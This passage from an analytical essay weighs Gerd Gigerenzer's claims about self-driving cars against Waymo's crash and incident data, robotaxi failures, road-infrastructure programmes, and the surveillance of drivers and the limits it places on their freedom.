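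Whether two trips are "equivalent" depends partly on when they happen. Human drivers crash far more often per mile late at night, when taxis do a lot of their business. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million miles of Waymo's driving with human driving in the same places, at the same hours and on the same days. They found that people driving where and when Waymo's cars drive would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the general average. By this measure, Waymo's rate of serious and fatal injuries was 90 percent lower than that of human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues also work for Waymo, but the independent IIHS study, published six months after Zipper's article, found a large advantage too. Zipper's doubt that Waymo's cars crash less often than people on city streets no longer seems justified, though the same doubt still seems reasonable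 for Tesla and Zoox, since neither publishes the mileage needed to make the comparison.

At a conference covered by Streetsblog NYC (2026), Zipper also objected that robotaxis may lead people to take more car trips or to give up public transport, which is much safer than any car. Crash rates per mile can't settle this. Waymo answers that driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit. That seems wrong, because if robotaxis replaced ordinary cars, total driving would have to reach about five times its present level before crashes increased, but if they replaced trains and buses, almost any growth would add crashes.

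In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, so each mile a passenger travelled took about 1.9 miles of driving. An 82 percent reduction in injury crashes per mile driven is therefore a reduction of roughly 65 percent per mile travelled, compared with people driving themselves.

### Failures in unusual situations

Crash rates leave out many driving errors in which the car doesn't hit anything. These errors matter more for Gigerenzer's argument, since he expects algorithms to fail when conditions differ from the past.

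The largest such failure came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out the traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood in the road with their hazard lights blinking while people drove around them.

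A single dark traffic light was a familiar problem that Waymo's cars could handle, but the company had not planned for thousands at once. Better software can reduce the cars' requests for help, but only another blackout of that size would show whether the problem has gone.

Flooded roads and road works caused trouble for driverless taxis in 2026. In April an empty Waymo drove into high water in San Antonio after heavy rain, and the company updated the software of its whole fleet. Waymo has also had to suspend service in Atlanta because its cars could not cope with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Even a Level 5 car is allowed to stop for a flooded road, so the fault in San Antonio was that the car did not recognise one. Human drivers also make this mistake, and some die as a result.

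Several cars also entered sections of freeway closed for construction. Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles in June and kept them off freeways until the end of July. Earlier, a car had sunk into wet concrete after misidentifying it as drivable road. Floods, closed lanes and fresh concrete are uncommon, but engineers know they occur, so they are not examples of Knight's uncertainty, which concerns outcomes that nobody has listed.

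Every American driver learns to stop for school buses that are letting children on or off, but in late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past them. Waymo changed the software, the district reported further violations, and in December the company issued a recall. Because the situation was familiar and the first software change did not fix the problem, the failure counts against Waymo's engineering more than it supports the stable-world principle.

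If traffic kept producing new kinds of trouble at a constant rate, one would expect collisions per mile to stop falling, or to rise as the cars entered new places. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that reported incidents involving automated cars in the United States fell from about 9.4 per million driverless miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while the mileage more than tripled. Part of that fall may be due to a change in reporting rules, since in June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents. California's figures are more useful because the state counts any contact, however slight. Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions per million miles there for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters available.

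### What the engineers expect

People who build these systems are more cautious than the crash figures might suggest. In August 2026 Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai gave Axios some technical reasons for his view that better AI alone is no shortcut. Companies such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo tried this and found that such a system alone could not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Thirumalai pointed out that even the best AI models still produce made-up answers, and a passenger in a moving car cannot ask for another. Waymo also found that its cars detect their surroundings far better with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) together than with any of them missing, whereas Tesla relies on cameras alone.

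Gigerenzer could take some comfort from the fact that a company with more than 200 million driverless miles does not trust a learned model to handle traffic by itself. But most of the remedies Thirumalai describes are in the car, as extra sensors and safeguards around the model.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for driving until 2022, gave a similar warning in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled a Waymo demonstration ride from around 2014 that went perfectly, but he still did not consider the problem solved. He measures progress in "nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. In his experience, each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thought his team had gained two or three in his five years at Tesla.

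By that reckoning, progress is slow but has no obvious limit, since each round of work cuts failures by a factor of ten. Gigerenzer's claim about Level 5 is true only if there is a limit that keeps cars from matching human drivers across all the conditions people drive in. Waymo's cars have not yet reached such a limit on the city streets where they operate. Snowbound roads and unfamiliar countryside would be harder, and Waymo's published figures do not yet cover either.

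## Have roads and people been adapted, and at what cost to freedom?

The idea of changing the world to suit driverless cars is older than Gigerenzer's book. In April 2018 the World Economic Forum's *We're not ready for driverless cars* argued of the new technology that "we first have to adapt the world to its requirements". A car's sensors cannot detect a jam ten miles ahead, so cars would need to get that information over fast mobile networks, from one another and from roadside computers. Countries would have to pay for many more antennas and roadside units. One British project was already equipping 40 miles of road in Coventry and Warwickshire.

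Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, had asked for smaller changes in a 2016 essay for *Wired*. According to Highways Magazine, Ng and a colleague wrote that "modest changes" to infrastructure were essential and that making self-driving cars drive like people was "not feasible". They wanted road crews to log their work before starting it, police to have a reliable way of directing cars, and cities to paint clearer lane markings.

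Brad Templeton, in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, answered with what he calls the first law of robocars, which is to leave the infrastructure alone. A car that needs altered roads can go only where they exist, and cities work much more slowly than software improves. Templeton thought it cheaper to map any road than to rebuild it.

Ng went further in 2018, when a reporter for The Verge asked whether self-driving cars could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. He thought many could do so at a crossing, but that it would be better to work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, was appalled. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he attributes the remarks to a "Professor Confused", hoping that Ng had not made them. Self-driving cars were promoted as a way to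 end road deaths on existing streets. Brooks replied that if governments could change everyone's behaviour on request, they should do it at once and save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year.

But Brooks had already warned in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars* that the cars might become social outcasts, and in the comments under his reply to Ng he wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, over decades. He also predicted that companies would confine the cars to certain areas sooner than the public would accept poor safety from them.

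### Gigerenzer's two futures

Gigerenzer thinks AI generally requires the world to adapt to it, because of the stable-world principle. In traffic, that largely means making people predictable. Forbes presents the need for adaptation as a general rule of the book and gives the example of people who stay upstairs at night for fear of setting off the burglar alarm.

The book describes two possible futures for driving, one of which is the redesign of roads for Level 4 cars. Gigerenzer told Fractal that this redesign "may eventually mean that we humans will no longer be allowed to drive".

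In the other future, people keep driving, with AI that both helps and watches them. Gigerenzer, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book, expects insurers and police to do more to bring this about than carmakers. It starts with telematics insurance, which sets the premium by how a person actually drives. A box in the car records four features of the driving. For each, the driver begins the month with 100 points and loses some at every lapse, such as 20 for the first rapid acceleration. The insurer then weights the points that remain and adds them up:

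safety score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄

Here *p* is the number of points left for a feature and *w* is its weight. Rapid acceleration and harsh braking share the largest weight, followed by speeding. If that largest weight were 0.4, a single rapid acceleration would lower the score by 8 points.

Gigerenzer grants that the formula is open to inspection and that it treats a careful young driver more fairly than a flat rate for the young. But it also penalises driving at night and in cities, which hospital staff may be unable to avoid, and almost all such schemes ignore texting at the wheel. He worries more that the box could next send its record of speeding to the police as well, and that the car could take the fine straight from the driver's account. In a survey he conducted, one-third of adults favoured cars that report traffic violations to the police. Support was higher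 among people over 60 than among those under 30.

Performative Bafflement quotes a passage that describes the general method as "24-7 surveillance and behavior modification through immediate reward and punishment". Forbes connects this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who believed that freedom is a cause of many social problems and proposed training people to behave well by rewarding them.

Gigerenzer thinks such methods suit autocratic governments. In a 2022 Spectator interview, *I fear people adapt too much*, he says that AI works better "the more controlled the environment is" and points to Chinese cities where a low social credit score can keep people off planes and fast trains. (China has no single national score for individuals. Its travel bans fall mostly on people who have defied court orders, usually to pay a debt.) He fears that people will "adapt too much and just lean back"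 while the companies behind AI change their lives, but he is not worried about superintelligence.

The argument claims both that AI needs predictable people and that AI gives governments and companies new means of control. These claims need separate evidence, because the second could be true even if the stable-world principle were false. For example, a box that reports speeding works just as well when drivers are erratic.

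Gigerenzer also told The Spectator that mass surveillance fails because searching for a few people among millions produces many false alarms. If cameras scan a million faces for 300 wanted people and wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand, they will raise about 1,000 false alarms. This objection is sound for hunting rare criminals, but it applies much less to catching speeding drivers, because speeding is common and a car can measure its own speed directly.

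### Roads, bans and pedestrians by late 2026

The closest thing to Gigerenzer's wired highway is in Japan. In March 2025 the government began giving self-driving trucks priority in one lane along about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, but only on weekday nights. In Michigan, the state and a private company have fitted sensors along three miles of one lane of Interstate 94, which ordinary drivers can still use. Waymo's taxis share ordinary streets with everyone else.

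China has gone much further with roadside equipment. In July 2024 its government chose 20 cities and groups of cities to pilot what it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration. Cameras and other sensors at junctions send passing cars data on what is round the corner and when the lights will change, much as the World Economic Forum had proposed. This is the best evidence for Gigerenzer's forecast about infrastructure. It shows that a government will pay to make roads easier for self-driving cars, but it doesn't show that the cars need this help. WeRide, one of the large Chinese operators, also runs driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi, which would be difficult if its cars depended on Chinese roadside equipment.

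No country has banned human drivers from its ordinary roads. San Francisco closed much of Market Street to private cars in 2020 and let Waymo's robotaxis in in 2025, so they can now use blocks where residents can't drive their own cars. But the city banned private cars to speed up buses and protect pedestrians, and buses and taxis with human drivers still use the street.

Pedestrians in several American states and cities have gained more freedom to cross the street where they choose. In 2021, Virginia barred police from stopping people merely for jaywalking. Under California's Freedom to Walk Act, in force since 2023, police may fine someone for crossing outside a crosswalk only if a reasonably careful person would have seen an immediate danger of collision. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024. Supporters of these changes mainly objected to unequal policing, and driverless cars played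 little part in the debate. Still, California's law made pedestrians harder to predict as Waymo's fleet there was growing.

The pressure Gigerenzer describes could still build if driverless cars became a large share of traffic. *Automatisch fahren* (2024), an opinion piece in the German transport journal Internationales Verkehrswesen, argues that cars that always yield would come to a standstill in a busy street once people learned to walk out in front of them. To keep deliveries and emergency vehicles moving, a city would have to stop people from crossing between junctions or on a red light. The article mentions fences along the roadway, as in Tokyo, but rejects them. Most streets still have too few robotaxis to test this.

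### What the companies changed instead

Brooks was right that the cars would be confined. Each operator limits its cars to streets they can handle and expands the area as the cars improve. Waymo also prepares detailed maps before it opens an area, roughly as Templeton recommended. People drive the streets in cars with sensors, software turns the recordings into a map, and staff review it. The map shows where the lanes run and where to look for each traffic light, so the car's software can focus on whatever is moving or has changed.

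Remote assistance covers some of the remaining difficulties. Waymo's staff can propose a path, which the car checks against its sensor data and may reject. Templeton had expected staff to help this way when a road no longer matched its map or someone was directing traffic by hand.

Companies have said little about how often the cars need help. In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, Kyle Vogt, put it at 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex city traffic. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any moment for roughly 3,000 cars. If each assistant deals with one car at a time, then at most

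70 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 2.3 percent

of the fleet can be getting help at once. The cars clearly drive themselves nearly all the time. But the service still relies on human judgement for some of the situations that Gigerenzer says algorithms handle badly, and the San Francisco blackout of 2025 showed what happens when too many cars ask at the same moment.

New legal duties have fallen mostly on the operators. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the operator when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The operator must staff an emergency telephone line and give each car a two-way voice link so that police and fire crews can talk to someone. When emergency officials mark off an area, the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Firefighters have to learn how to deal with an empty car in their way, but this is a far smaller adaptation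 than Gigerenzer predicted.

### Cars that report on people

Gigerenzer's second future has come closer to happening than his first. He warned in the book that most new cars already send their makers data such as the car's location and any harsh braking, and that carmakers would not say who else received it. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and selling data on their driving without proper consent. Consumer reporting agencies bought the data, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set premiums. In January 2026 the commission barred General Motors from giving such data to these agencies for five years.

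Automatic reporting to the police has not become general practice, though courts can use what a car has recorded. Gigerenzer describes a fatal crash in the state of Georgia after which police took the data from a driver's black box without a warrant, and a court found the driver guilty of reckless driving and speeding. New cars in the European Union must warn a driver who exceeds the speed limit, but the driver can override the warning, and the system does not inform the police. Since July 2026, Virginia courts have been able to order some people convicted of reckless driving to fit a device that keeps their car within the speed limit.

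Robotaxis carry cameras that film everyone nearby. Police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, have used search warrants to obtain Waymo's recordings, and in 2025 the Los Angeles police published footage from a Waymo car while looking for a hit-and-run driver. Templeton had imagined a harsher use, in which passengers tired of people stepping out in front of them would send the videos to the police, who would run face recognition on them and email the worst offender 50 tickets at once. He did not want streets that belonged only to cars, but thought society could control the balance between cars and pedestrians.

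No American city runs such a system. Some Chinese cities were using face recognition against jaywalkers before they had driverless taxis, so the surveillance did not depend on self-driving cars. In 2018 the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu was publicly shamed for jaywalking in Ningbo after a camera detected her face in an advertisement on the side of a passing bus. Gigerenzer expects this kind of mistake from machine vision.

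### Is freedom at risk?

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, argues in *Driving in the Networked Age* for banning human-driven cars "in many contexts", though people could still drive for pleasure on race tracks or remote public roads. He expects the public to demand the bans eventually. Gigerenzer thinks human drivers would have to be banned because self-driving cars cannot cope with them, whereas Hoffman wants a ban because networked self-driving cars would drive so much better than people. The low crash rates that count against Gigerenzer's view of traffic therefore make his fear of a ban more plausible.

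A ban on human driving still looks distant. *A Future Without Human Driving* (2020), an article in a Georgetown law journal, cites a 2018 survey in which 71 percent of people were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The article predicts that such fears will slow adoption until confidence grows, as happened with elevators without operators.

Another objection is that road rules have always traded freedom for safety. Licences, speed limits and drink-driving laws all restrict drivers, and few people call them tyranny. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Americans came to accept road deaths in exchange for freedom and mobility. Deaths peaked in the 1970s at an average of more than 50,000 a year, before better technology and pressure from safety campaigners brought them down. The historian Peter Norton writes in *Fighting Traffic*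 (2008) that people walked freely in American streets before the 1920s, and that "jaywalking" became an offence only after a campaign by motoring interests. This history supports Gigerenzer's claim that people adapt to machines, although those cars had human drivers.

Driverless cars also give freedom to people who cannot drive. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a prototype from Google, whose car project later became Waymo. The right to drive could not have given him that freedom. Armbruster similarly argues that the book's gloomy view of digital networks in general should be weighed against the access they give to knowledge and to other people.

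Gigerenzer's case is stronger on who controls the car. Someone who drives their own car can go anywhere at any hour, and in an older car they can do so without leaving a record. A robotaxi passenger needs an account, and the company can record each trip and decide where its cars will go. Waymo withdrew from downtown Los Angeles during the protests of June 2025, after people set several of its cars on fire. California's two-minute rule is sensible when a building is burning, but officials could use the same power to keep cars away from a demonstration. Such restrictions are a minor inconvenience while people can still drive themselves, but they would amount to control over who may travel if people could not.

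Gigerenzer's remedy is for people to understand the technology and resist the surveillance. He told Lewis that many are "sleepwalking into surveillance" because it is convenient. Forbes cites a 2019 survey in which 75 percent of Germans said they would pay nothing to keep their data private online, so people may well accept surveillance for convenience even if no government requires it. The order against General Motors suggests that regulators can limit some of this surveillance on behalf of people who never read a privacy policy.

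### Gigerenzer's later statements

Gigerenzer has not publicly withdrawn the prediction. The show notes to his interview with El Podcast recommend *AI Snake Oil*, published in September 2024, so the interview presumably took place after that. They list "city redesign for robo-taxis" among the topics and attribute the slow progress of self-driving to an unstable world as well as to limits on computing power. By then Waymo was carrying paying passengers through San Francisco and Los Angeles without such a redesign. The notes describe the deeper danger as "the dumbing-down of people and loss of autonomy" and credit Europe with pushing for regulation.

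Nahai (2026) interviewed Gigerenzer about stable and unstable worlds, technological paternalism, predictive policing and conditioning in the 26 April podcast episode *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction*. None of the episode's chapter headings mentions cars. His general theory and worry about surveillance have evidently stayed the same, while the forecast about roads has become less prominent.
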